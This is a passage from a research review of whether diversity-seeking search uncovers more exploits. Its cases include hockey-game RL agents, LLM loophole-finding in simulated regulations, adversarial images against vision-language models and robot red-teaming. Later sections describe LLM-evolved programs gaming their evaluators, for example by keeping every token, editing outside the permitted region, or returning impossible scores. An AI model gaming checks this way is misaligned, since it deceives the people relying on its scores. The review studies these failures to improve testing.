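The recognisable objects also exploited the classifier to some extent. Several consisted of multiple copies of one thing, such as bananas or matchsticks, because repetition raised the classifier's confidence. Letting the background colour evolve also helped significantly, which fits the researchers' suspicion that a classifier might recognise a fish only against a blue background. When they 3D-printed five of the objects and photographed them, the classifier's first choice was right only for the starfish, and it labelled the hammerhead shark a hammer.

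The evidence on whether the archive improved the images is mixed. Clune writes that goal switching proved essential for avoiding local optima in the Innovation Engine. This seems to conflict with the 2014 remark that single-category evolution gave the same results. They could both be true if either method produces images that fool the network, but the archive reaches higher confidence in categories where a single-category search gets stuck.

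In a later experiment with sounds (University of Oslo, 2024), separate runs for ten categories scored about as well as the archive did in those categories, with a lot of variation. The separate runs needed much more complex genomes to reach those scores. The researchers had not expected them to score so well and suspect that their own narrow choice of categories was the reason.

### How often elites came from another category

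The Oslo project also counted goal switches. On average, each sound category had 34.3 new champions during a run, and 21.7 of them (63.2%) were offspring of another category's champion. The project reports a share of 17.9% for the original image experiments.

Even the lower figure is large enough to matter, since it means that more than one in six new champions came from outside their category. But most improvements were local. If the search picked parents evenly from 1,000 champions, a category's own champion produced only 1 offspring in 1,000, yet those offspring supplied about 82% of its new champions. Ignoring images that held several categories at once, an offspring was more than 4,000 times as likely to win its parent's category as to win any other given category. At this rate, an exploit spreads much more slowly than in a model where offspring land in random cells.

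*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) provides some evidence of how lineages move through an archive in which each cell scores candidates on a different random set of 5 out of 14 functions. When an offspring displaced an elite, its new cell shared an average of 1.90 functions with its parent's cell, only slightly more than the 1.79 expected for two random sets. Preventing offspring from leaving their parent's cell reduced replacements and increased the number of unique solutions in the archive. This is consistent with the similar lizard and dog images, since a lineage that moves between niches leaves related candidates in each. These counts don't distinguish the spread of exploits from the spread of good designs.

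### Models since 2014

LeNet and AlexNet are now obsolete. Current vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so they aren't restricted to 1,000 labels and can state that an image shows nothing in particular. They still make confident mistakes. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used publicly available models to make subtle changes to images, then gave the images to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or overlook explicit content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

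Those attacks alter a meaningful picture in ways that people barely notice, whereas the 2014 images never meant anything to a human viewer. A closer parallel may be models' overconfidence about pictures that are hard to make out. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on increasingly corrupted images and found that they remained overconfident as their answers got worse.

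Confidence also remains a poor score for an optimizer to maximize. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked four vision-language models, raising their confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones without changing the answers. An archive that ranked images by confidence could therefore fill with images whose scores were inflated, even if every label were correct. None of these three experiments evolved images from noise, so they don't establish how many kinds of nonsense images a current model would accept.

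## Whether diversity-seeking search finds more exploits in direct comparisons

A fair test would run two searches against the same evaluator on the same budget, one with a reward for variety and one without, and count the exploits each found. Few researchers have done this. In the best example, a hockey game, ordinary training found two ways to beat the goalie, and training that ruled out tricks already found discovered ten. Experiments with simulated regulations and robot tests give more mixed results, and several of them compare a diversity-seeking search only with random sampling.

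### Ten ways to beat a goalie

Electronic Arts has testers play development versions of its ice hockey game *NHL 26* to find shots that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily. They must repeat the search whenever the developers change the goalie or the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a method for automating part of this work.

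They started with ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent controls one forward against the goalie, using the same sticks and buttons as a human player. It can act only once every five frames, so it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It earns a reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots the game rates as promising. Training stops when the agent reaches a 90% chance of scoring or goes 50,000 steps without improving.

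As a control, Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents in this way, each from a different random start. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine agents learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned a backhand from the right. If each run had a 14% chance of settling on a third pattern, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the 20 did.

RAID trains agents one after another and uses exclusion. When an agent has finished training, the program watches it score 100 goals and records its strategy z, which consists of the average position of the puck when the agent shoots and its most common type of shot. The reward for later agents is then

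r(z) = 0 if an earlier strategy used the same type of shot from within 2 metres

r(z) = the ordinary reward otherwise

The development team helped choose this rule, which lets the agents find other exploits without anyone first fixing the goalie. With ordinary training, the developers would have to fix the snapshot and backhand exploits before the agents were likely to find others.

Ten iterations of RAID took 14 hours, an average of 84 minutes each, which is within the range for ordinary runs. They found ten strategies, including the two familiar ones. That is five times as many as ordinary training found, in half as many runs.

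Some of these may be good hockey rather than exploits. The researchers showed the results of their first use of RAID to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Those exploits were still in the game because the experiments used an outdated version. Electronic Arts doesn't identify the six, but at most two can be the patterns that ordinary training found, so RAID presumably found at least four exploits that ordinary training missed.

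This is good evidence that diversity-seeking search finds more types of exploit on the same budget. It provides no evidence that the search finds its first exploit sooner, because the first agent in RAID has nothing to avoid and trains exactly like an ordinary agent.

The yield fell as the list grew. In a 48-hour run of 30 iterations, the first ten agents all passed the 10% scoring rate that RAID requires before it adds a strategy to the list, as did six of the next ten and three of the last ten. The researchers then stopped the run.

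### Slipping past the exclusion rule

Some agents found ways to score without shooting. At first the program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals, and later agents could still earn the full reward for them. The final rule covers these goals by using the puck's last position before the goal.

Another agent shot from two different places, depending on where it started. The program recorded the average position, and about a third of the agent's shots came from more than 2 metres from that point. Later agents could still earn a reward for those shots.

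In an extreme case, the rule would fail completely. Suppose an agent takes half its shots from one spot and half from another 5 metres away. The recorded average lies midway between them, 2.5 metres from each. The rule then excludes a piece of ice from which the agent never shoots, and the next agent can learn exactly the same behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest recording clusters of positions instead of an average.

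The agent that shot from two places earned no extra reward in training for evading the rule, because its strategy affects only the agents after it. But training does reward a later agent for repeating the trick, and each repeat would add a strategy to the list without adding an exploit type.

Even a perfect rule would leave some doubt about the count. The twelfth and thirteenth agents from the long run shot from almost the same place, but they skated in from opposite sides and used different types of shot. RAID counts these as two strategies, but the developers would have to decide whether they exploit two weaknesses in the goalie or one.

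### Patching loopholes in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, applied a similar exclusion to rules written in English. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulations. A language model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, and writes a plan for earning a high score, without being prompted to look for loopholes. Another model works out which actions the plan involves and how many points they would earn. In one example, the model plays an airline passenger who gets a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.

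The Historical subset has 32 regulations with loopholes that governments or other institutions later closed by amendment. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments and used them as an answer key. Their main measure, recall, is the percentage of amendments for which a search found a matching strategy. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

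After each round, the system writes a patch for every loophole that worked and adds it to the prompt. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns

R = η + q

where q runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank in its round, and η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. The model therefore has to find a new loophole to keep earning, but it also has to score well.

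Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each limited to 60 plans per regulation. In one-pass sampling, the model writes all 60 plans without patches. Repeated prompting adds patches as it goes but never trains the model. Reinforcement learning adds patches and trains the model on the rewards, in ten rounds of six plans. EvoPrompt keeps a population of plans and uses a language model to combine and mutate the best ones.

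| Method | Patches | Training | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | No | No | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | Yes | No | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | In the score | No | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning had the highest recall on only one of the three subsets, Historical. The Synthetic subset has 20 invented regulations, each built around a planted loophole, and the Fictional subset places the same 20 in imaginary worlds. EvoPrompt had the highest recall on the Synthetic subset, by a small margin. One-pass sampling, which uses no patches or training, had the highest recall on the Fictional subset.

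Liu and colleagues explain that once a search has found the planted loophole, there is little left to find. That could explain why the gaps between methods are smaller, but not why their order reverses. The change of wording alone seems to matter a lot, since one-pass sampling gained 16 points when the same loopholes were moved to imaginary worlds, while reinforcement learning hardly changed. The figures have no error ranges, so a lead of seven or eight points on one subset is only moderate evidence.

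### Exclusion with and without learning

The first two rows of the table show how patches affect a model that doesn't learn. Adding them lowered recall by 10.9 points on the Historical subset and 9.7 on the Fictional, and raised it by 2.3 on the Synthetic. Telling such a model what it can no longer do therefore didn't help overall.

Once the patches were in place, reinforcement learning raised recall over repeated prompting by 18.4 points on the Historical subset, 5.5 on the Synthetic and 1.2 on the Fictional.

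SocioHack did not test reinforcement learning without patches. The trained model might have found just as many loopholes without them, or it might have settled on one profitable plan, as the hockey agents did. RAID does include this kind of comparison, since its 20 control runs used learning without exclusion. Exclusion made a large difference in that game.

Part of the Historical result also can't come from learning to get round patches, because the system writes a patch only after a loophole has worked. The first strategy that reinforcement learning discovered for each regulation matched 44.4% of the amendments on average, against 31.9% for repeated prompting. This 12.5-point gap should have arisen before there were any patches. After the first strategy, reinforcement learning gained another 16.9 points, repeated prompting 10.9, and one-pass sampling 20.

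A single plan can match so many amendments because it can combine several loopholes. One plan for the airline passenger matched nine of the ten amendments for that regulation. It included booking a connecting flight and leaving at the stopover, taking only hand luggage so that no bag went on to the final destination, and keeping the frequent-flyer account separate. A hockey agent has to settle on one or two shots, so an ordinary search misses many more exploits that exclusion can then find.

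Patches can also inflate the number of exploits counted. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five regulations and recorded between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. Scores usually peaked early, and many later plans reused the old mechanism, reworded to fit the patches better. In the regulations on drug patents and credit cards, patches often blocked the visible way of earning points but left the underlying loophole open. Like the hockey agent's second shooting position, these plans were old exploits that the rule did not detect.

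Another of their experiments varied the randomness of the model's writing, a cruder source of variety. On three Historical regulations, average recall was 57% at the lowest setting, 70% at the normal one and 80% at the highest, as expected if variety helps a search find loopholes. But if each regulation has ten amendments, as the airline one does, the increase is only from 17 to 24 amendments out of 30. A bonus for less predictable wording, another way to encourage randomness, showed no clear trend.

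SocioHack also reports the share of strategies that matched a known loophole, which was 90.9% with reinforcement learning, 84.3% with one-pass sampling and 79.3% with repeated prompting. Repeated prompting, which used patches without training, again had a lower figure than one-pass sampling.

### Faults in trained policies

Software testers have studied the related problem of finding situations in which a trained program fails. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) tested three policies, programs that choose an action at each step of a task. One lands a spacecraft, one walks on two legs over obstacles, and one drives a taxi around a grid.

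Mazouni and colleagues kept the policies fixed and searched for starting situations that made them fail. The starting situation was the initial force on the spacecraft, a row of 15 obstacles for the walker, and the positions of the taxi, passenger and destination for the taxi. They used novelty search and MAP-Elites, which scored a situation higher the less reward the policy earned.

Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated everything ten times. The table compares the number of faults each method found with the number random testing found.

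| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Spacecraft | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MDPFuzz, an existing testing tool, also favours variety, because it prioritizes situations that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events. No method in the experiment selected only for low reward. MAP-Elites could therefore have succeeded because it favours situations the policy handles badly, and an ordinary optimizer that did the same might have found as many faults or more.

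Novelty search tests variety more cleanly because it doesn't use the reward. It found many more faults than random testing in two tasks and fewer in the third. Its results varied a lot between runs, especially for the spacecraft.

These totals count every failing situation separately, so two nearly identical crashes count as two faults. Mazouni and colleagues also counted how many cells of a 50 × 50 grid of behaviours contained at least one failure. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search found them in 138% more. The differences for the walker and the taxi were not significant.

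Even the extra cells may not represent new kinds of fault. The spacecraft's descriptors were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. Mazouni and colleagues found that its final states in failed runs were up to 30% closer together under the diversity-seeking methods than under random testing. They suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. If so, the larger count reflects one weakness filling many cells.

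### The choice of descriptor

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the comparison for the walker with four pairs of descriptors, drawn from measurements such as distance from the goal, body angle and the force on the joints. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more faults than random testing, while novelty search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more.

The difference makes sense because MAP-Elites breeds from situations that the policy already handles badly, which gives it some guidance even when the descriptor is poor. Novelty search has only the descriptor to guide it. If the descriptor measures something unrelated to falling over, the search uses its evaluations to explore different kinds of successful walking.

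Despite the 90% gain, the number of cells containing a failure barely changed with any of the four pairs. Novelty search found many more situations that made the robot fall, but not many more kinds of fall, at least as the descriptors measured them.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), another testing tool, shows a similar dependence on the choice of descriptors. It used MAP-Elites to find images of the digit 5 that a classifier misread, and roads on which a simulated self-driving car left its lane. For the car, a grid based on how it drove had failures in 53.4 cells on average, compared with as few as 10.5 for some other pairs of descriptors.

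DeepHyperion found far more failures than its rivals in the same computing time. On the digits, it found between 1,163 and 7,292 per run, depending on the descriptors, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. But these comparisons don't show what a plain search for misread digits would have found. DeepJanus also rewards distance between its solutions and looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of a failure, while DLFuzz alters pixels to activate more of the network. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) has a similar limitation. It used a form of MAP-Elites to find weaknesses in agents that play a football video game, and compared the method with stripped-down versions that sampled situations at random.

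### A fault is not quite an exploit

In a search for faults, the candidate is the test situation, and its score rises as the policy does worse. A fair landscape that makes the walker fall has scored as intended, because the tester wants to find failures. The policy hasn't exploited anything either, since it earned a low reward.

An exploit in this kind of search would be an unfair test, such as a pit too wide for any robot to cross. Mazouni and colleagues avoided this for the walker by spacing the obstacles so that a perfect policy could pass them all. DeepHyperion's digits are more doubtful, because some of its bold 5s had a stroke that closed into a loop, and Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that these could be taken for a 6 or a 9. If a person would also read the altered image as a 6, the classifier made no mistake and the search found an exploit.

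The hockey agents fit both descriptions because they earned a high score in a way the game's designers would reject, which also revealed a fault in the goalie.

Searches for faults are still relevant because they also look for several kinds of high-scoring candidate on a limited budget. They can show whether searching for variety finds more kinds than searching for the worst failure, but their numbers are not counts of exploits.

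### Against a single-objective search

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, included a single-objective control. They simulated a robot arm that helps a person using a joystick to reach for one of several bottles, and that has to guess which bottle the person wants. The search varied the positions of the bottles and the errors in the person's path. Scenarios scored higher the longer the robot took, up to ten seconds.

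They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that samples candidates around a central point, then repeatedly moves and reshapes the sampled region to favour the best ones. Each method tried 10,000 scenarios, in five trials for each set-up. In one set-up, the descriptors were the distance between two bottles and how rationally the person appeared to steer. MAP-Elites filled 62.8% of the cells, compared with 24.8% for CMA-ES and 22.3% for random sampling. In the other two set-ups, CMA-ES filled fewer cells than random sampling.

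A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a failure, because the robot may have reached the bottle quickly. The scenarios in CMA-ES's cells were worse for the robot on average. In that set-up, the total time divided by the number of filled cells is about 7.3 seconds for CMA-ES and 6.4 for MAP-Elites, and CMA-ES also had the higher average in the other two. MAP-Elites had the higher total because it filled many more cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis don't report how many cells contained a complete failure, so the experiment shows that MAP-Elites covered more cells but not that it found more faults.

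The researchers looked closely at the failures MAP-Elites found. In some, the person steered badly and the robot moved to the wrong bottle. In others, which surprised the researchers, the person steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood behind the other and the robot stopped at the nearer one. These two kinds of failure were far apart in the archive but had the same cause, a term in the robot's cost function that made it too confident about any bottle it was close to. Removing that term fixed both examples.

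*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) gives a more direct count. It compares a genetic algorithm that selected only for the predicted chance of failure with a search that also rewarded difference from the scenarios it had already chosen. Both used the same kind of model to predict failures without running the simulator. Bartlett and colleagues ran each search 50 times per task, then grouped the failures by how the vehicle or robot had moved.

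On a parking task, the search that rewarded diversity found fewer failures than the single-objective search (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more groups of failures (7 against 5), as the argument for diversity predicts. It also found more groups on a driving task (5.5 against 3). On a walking robot, both searches found only one group.

The advantage depended on how the program chose its final scenarios. It normally chose the scenario that best balanced failure and difference. When it chose based only on the highest predicted chance of failure, the number of groups in the parking task fell to 4, fewer than the single-objective search found.

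Bartlett and colleagues also report that their search took 18% to 67% less time to reach its first failure, but this result is hard to interpret. The single-objective search took almost exactly 150.5 seconds on both the parking task and the walking robot, with little variation between runs. A real delay before the first discovery would vary much more. The 150.5 seconds looks like a fixed period of searching before any tests are run, whereas their search could stop early if it was no longer improving.

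Counting groups matters because raw totals can contain a lot of repetition. *DreamTest* (2026), which tested similar agents, gives an extreme example. On the driving task, a genetic algorithm found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 were exact replays and the other 3.8 formed about one group. When the program used the same predictive models to rank scenarios instead of evolving them, it found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

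### The same optimizer with and without a reward for variety

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the reward. They tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The search could move the objects, the camera and the light, and change some colours. Both versions of the search used CMA-ES to propose these changes, and each had 3,200 robot attempts, four per environment.

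The control rewarded CMA-ES only for a high failure rate. The other version used an archive and rewarded it for

Δ = P − t

where P is the robot's failure rate and t is a threshold for the cell. The archive sorts environments by the robot model's internal response to its first view of the scene. Each threshold starts at 0, and after every new environment it moves a tenth of the way towards P if P is higher.

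Suppose the robot fails three times out of four, so P is 0.75. The first such environment in a cell earns 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so the next one earns 0.675. After ten of them the threshold is about 0.49, and an eleventh earns only 0.26. The same failure rate in an empty cell would still earn 0.75. This excludes old kinds of failure less strictly than RAID does, because their reward shrinks gradually instead of vanishing.

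On two of the three robot models, both versions found similar numbers of usable failures. On the third, the hardest to break, the version with an archive found more. Its environments also looked more varied on all three robot models, according to an image model not used in the search. The control's environments clustered around a few arrangements that caused the most failures.

Zhao and colleagues think the archive helped on the third model because varied environments served as stepping stones. That fits the theory that searching for variety helps most where a high score is hard to reach directly. But this evidence comes from one robot model out of three, with three trials of each method. Varied pictures also don't prove that the search found more kinds of fault, since a robot might fail for the same reason under a red light and a blue one.

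The experiment also guarded against exploits specific to this kind of search by scoring an environment zero if the robot failed all four attempts, because the task might have been impossible. This rule excluded most environments when Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly from the whole permitted range. Those environments varied widely, but the robots failed in them so consistently that, out of 800, an average of 0 counted for one model, 29 for another and 179 for the third.

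## Exploits in archives of programs written by language models

A language model can supply the mutations in an evolutionary algorithm by rewriting part of one program to produce the next. Several such systems keep their programs in an archive like that of MAP-Elites, and their users often run into exploits. There is little evidence that the archives cause these exploits, because the experiments that found them changed several settings at once, and the largest comparison of search methods ranks the methods by score.

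### How a language model evolves programs

The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. The user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop that both systems use.

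1. Pick a stored program as the parent.
2. Put its code in a prompt, along with the description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. Ask the language model for a change to the code.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

An early success could fill the whole collection with its descendants. To prevent this, both systems divide the collection into islands, separate populations that evolve on their own and periodically copy their best programs to one another. In OpenEvolve, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid.

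Unlike standard MAP-Elites, these systems usually favour high-scoring parents. A weak exploit can still keep its cell, but it has fewer offspring and is less likely to develop into a strong one.

### Program length and wording as descriptors

The grid can separate exploits from legitimate programs only if its axes measure something that differs between them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve with two axes, the length of the source code and how much the code differed from other code according to a text embedding model. Neither axis measures what a program does when it runs.

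In their experiments, deleting five characters turned an honest program into an exploit. A change that small would usually leave both programs in the same cell, where the exploit would replace the honest program because it scores higher. But an honest program and a much longer version of it can occupy two cells while doing the same thing. Length and wording are then like the paint colours in the earlier example, which let one exploit win every niche.

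Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, provide some evidence that a program's wording can change easily. They took 36 programs that had improved on the best score in their runs and gave a language model each program's original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median new score was 76% of the original. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, so some of the textual variety came from removing and restoring the same code.

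### A program that skipped the compression

Poudel and colleagues built CacheCraft to save memory. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. CacheCraft evolves programs that choose which tokens to drop from the cache. It scores each program by using it to compress the cache and then testing the model on part of RULER, a benchmark that mostly involves finding information in long texts.

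Each program rates the tokens and returns a list of those to keep. A program that must discard 88% of a 4,096-token prompt can keep 491 tokens. The best policy the project produced scored 84.6 at this level of compression, compared with about 70 for the best existing method in the test and 95.7 with no compression.

In four later runs, Poudel and colleagues raised the settings they expected to increase diversity. Two of the runs returned programs that scored 95.6, almost exactly the score without compression. This looked suspicious, so the researchers checked which tokens the programs kept and found that both kept all of them.

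The programs used a standard function that reorders the tokens so that the 491 highest-rated ones come last. The language model left out the next instruction, `[-k:]`, which would have kept only those 491, so the programs returned all 4,096 tokens. The evaluator did not check the length of the list.

When the researchers restored the missing instruction in both programs and tested them again, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The exploit had hidden this difference because a program that keeps every token gets the same score however badly it rates them. Once a lineage has the exploit, selection no longer favors good rating formulas, which may be why one of the two formulas was so poor.

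CacheCraft also had a minimal criterion. It first tested each program on 2% of the benchmark, and only programs that scored at least 45 could go on to the second test and enter the archive. In the longest run, about 12% of the generated programs passed the first test. The criterion excluded most honest attempts but not the exploit of discarding nothing, which passes easily. It would also have excluded any exploit that started out weak, however unusual.

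### Were the diversity settings to blame?

One earlier run used the same starting program and number of iterations (500), but fewer islands and a smaller population. Poudel and colleagues don't report an exploit in that run. The table compares it with the four later runs. A higher temperature makes the language model's output more random.

| Run | Islands | Population | Temperature | Migration | Best score |
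|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 15% every 20 generations | 73.4, at 83% compression |
| First | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 25% every 10 | 28.9 |
| Second | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 25% every 10 | 95.6, then 68.2 after the fix |
| Third | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 25% every 10 | 20.6 |
| Fourth | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 30% every 5 | 95.6, then 27.0 after the fix |

The earlier run is a poor control because it is only one run. If every run had a 50% chance of finding the exploit whatever its settings, a single run would miss it half the time. The project's first five runs also had three islands and no reported exploit, but they lasted no more than 500 iterations in total, the length of one later run, and used a version of the language model that reasons before it answers.

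The four later runs show no clear pattern either. The exploit appeared at temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0 but not at 0.7 or 1.2. The settings also had opposing effects, since more islands keep populations apart while more migration mixes them.

The reward for difference came from the MAP-Elites grids, not from any of these settings. OpenEvolve uses the grids whatever the number of islands, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them. Deleting five characters was enough to raise the score almost to the maximum, so a search for the single best score could presumably have found the exploit too.

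### A promising line displaced

A longer run, with 12 islands and 1,500 iterations, produced another case. By iteration 1,073, its best program rated tokens with the same three measurements as the project's best policy, although it had started from a quite different formula. The program scored 90.7 at 83% compression, close to the policy's 91.2.

By iteration 1,264, a program from an unrelated island had taken the lead with a score of 95.6. It too kept every token, but this time the language model had changed code outside the region that comments in the file marked as editable. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the region, and the software that applied the edits didn't restrict them to it. Poudel and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which checks on the output were active in this run.

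They call this a structurally different failure from the first. It required two faults, an unenforced boundary and a missing check on the number of tokens, but it raised the score through the same loophole. If exploits are classified by loophole, all three runs found the same type.

Poudel and colleagues write that the search discarded the promising line. The archive should have made this less likely, because a program on another island can take over a cell only after it or a descendant has migrated there. Perhaps a copy of the exploit migrated and took over the honest program's cell. The honest program may also have lost its cell to a better honest program, or kept its cell and lost only its place as the best in the run. Counting the exploits in each grid over time would distinguish these explanations.

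This run had no control with lower diversity. Poudel and colleagues started two more runs with different random seeds, but both stalled before they saved any results. So the run shows that an archive with 12 islands can fail to preserve a line of programs without the exploit, but it doesn't show that the archive or the islands caused the exploit.

### When one inflated score takes over

Ishibashi and colleagues are concerned about the reverse effect, that an exploit could destroy the diversity meant to keep the search going. If a program gets an inflated score, the search may keep choosing it as a parent until its descendants fill the population.

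The settings of their system, Vesper, show how quickly this could happen. Vesper has five islands with at most five programs each, and no MAP-Elites grid. It chooses a parent from the top 20% of an island 70% of the time. In a full island, the top 20% is one program, so if the highest-scoring program used an exploit, it would be the parent of 70% of the offspring. If every offspring of a program with the exploit inherited it and replaced the lowest-scoring program without it, the exploit would fill the island after about five offspring.

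The exploit would then spread, because Vesper copies the best programs from each island to the adjacent ones after every 50 programs. The five islands form a ring, so if copies go both ways, an exploit can reach all of them in two migrations, at most 100 programs after it first appears.

Vesper includes a detection step meant to prevent this. After the evaluator scores a program, a second language-model agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags cannot become parents.

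Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a geometry problem in which a program must pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. The researchers did two runs of 40 million tokens each for every combination of settings, using two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. In half the combinations, the agents could also look up past attempts in a database. The table shows the share of programs that the detector flagged, and the best valid score with and without detection.

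| Model | Past attempts available | Flagged | Best with detection | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without detection, the stronger model produced exploits that scored more than 10 billion, which is impossible for circles inside that square. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded every score above 3 before picking the best valid result for those runs.

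Detection didn't give a higher valid score in any of the four comparisons and gave a lower one in three, so their figures don't support their claim that it improved the stronger model's results. Detection also used part of the budget, and with the stronger model it reduced the number of programs by about a quarter.

If an inflated score ruins a search, the runs without detection should have done worse. They may have avoided this by finding good solutions early. Ishibashi and colleagues report that the stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, and a takeover after that couldn't have lowered the best score. A takeover could do much more damage on a problem that needs the whole budget. They didn't measure the diversity of the populations, so a takeover remains plausible but neither confirmed nor ruled out.

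### Whether niches contain a takeover

A MAP-Elites grid should slow an exploit's takeover of the archive. Even an exploit with a score of 10 billion holds only one cell at first, and if the search picks parents evenly, the exploit gets no more offspring than any other elite.

Much of this protection disappears if parent selection depends on the score. In CacheCraft, the chance of choosing a program is proportional to

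e^(0.7 × score + 0.3 × recency)

where recency is higher for newer programs. Take two equally recent programs, the exploit at 95.6 and an honest program at 68.2. If the formula uses scores from 0 to 1, so that they become 0.956 and 0.682, the exploit is only about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen. If it uses scores from 0 to 100, the exploit is about 200 million times as likely. A combined score of 0.085 that Poudel and colleagues report for a weak program suggests the first scale, which would have made a takeover fairly slow.

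CacheCraft's exploit also couldn't improve much on the score without compression. An exploit could dominate on either scale if the evaluator had no upper limit on scores, like the one for the circles.

The choice of axes also affects how easily exploits spread. If a grid sorts programs by length and wording, a small deletion can turn almost any legitimate program into an exploit in the same cell. Exploits can then take over the grid one cell at a time, without any offspring having to reach a distant cell.

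A grid that sorted CacheCraft's programs by the number of tokens they kept would separate the exploit from the legitimate programs. It would also create cells for partial exploits, such as a program that kept 600 tokens instead of 491, or one that kept 1,000. The exploit would not replace the legitimate programs, but the archive might contain more exploits than before.

Separating programs into islands only delays the spread of an exploit. Programs with high scores are chosen to migrate, so an exploit is usually among the first to leave its island. If it moves one island further in the same direction with each migration, it takes 40 generations to reach all the islands under the settings of CacheCraft's earlier run. It takes 80 generations with the nine islands of the later runs, and 55 with twelve islands, which exchange programs more often.

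*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate language-model agent runs each island and has its own grid. Each agent sees a list of the best programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use any of them. This is a possible safeguard, because an agent that read the code could turn down an exploit, but it could also copy the trick.

### Whole-file rewrites and small edits

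The language model can return either a few small edits or a whole new file. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (*Let the Barbarians In*, 2025) used OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They observed that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle. They give examples of this but no counts.

One task was to assign AI models to graphics processors with limited memory. A rewrite of the program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then hit an error whenever it tried to check the limit, but it caught the error and carried on. In another task, a program had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. A rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

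These exploits came from larger mutations, which are separate from diversity pressure. Mutation size determines how far a new program can differ from its parent. Diversity pressure acts later, when the search decides which programs to keep or reward. A search for a single best score could rewrite whole files, and an archive could use only small edits. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to run both kinds of search with both sizes of mutation.

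The size of a change may matter less than which parts of the file it can reach. The exploit in the memory task was possible because a rewrite can reach parts of the file that small edits are not supposed to touch. Cheng and colleagues argue that small edits would have protected the memory limit, which lies outside the editable region. CacheCraft's longer run shows that this works only if the software blocks edits outside that region.

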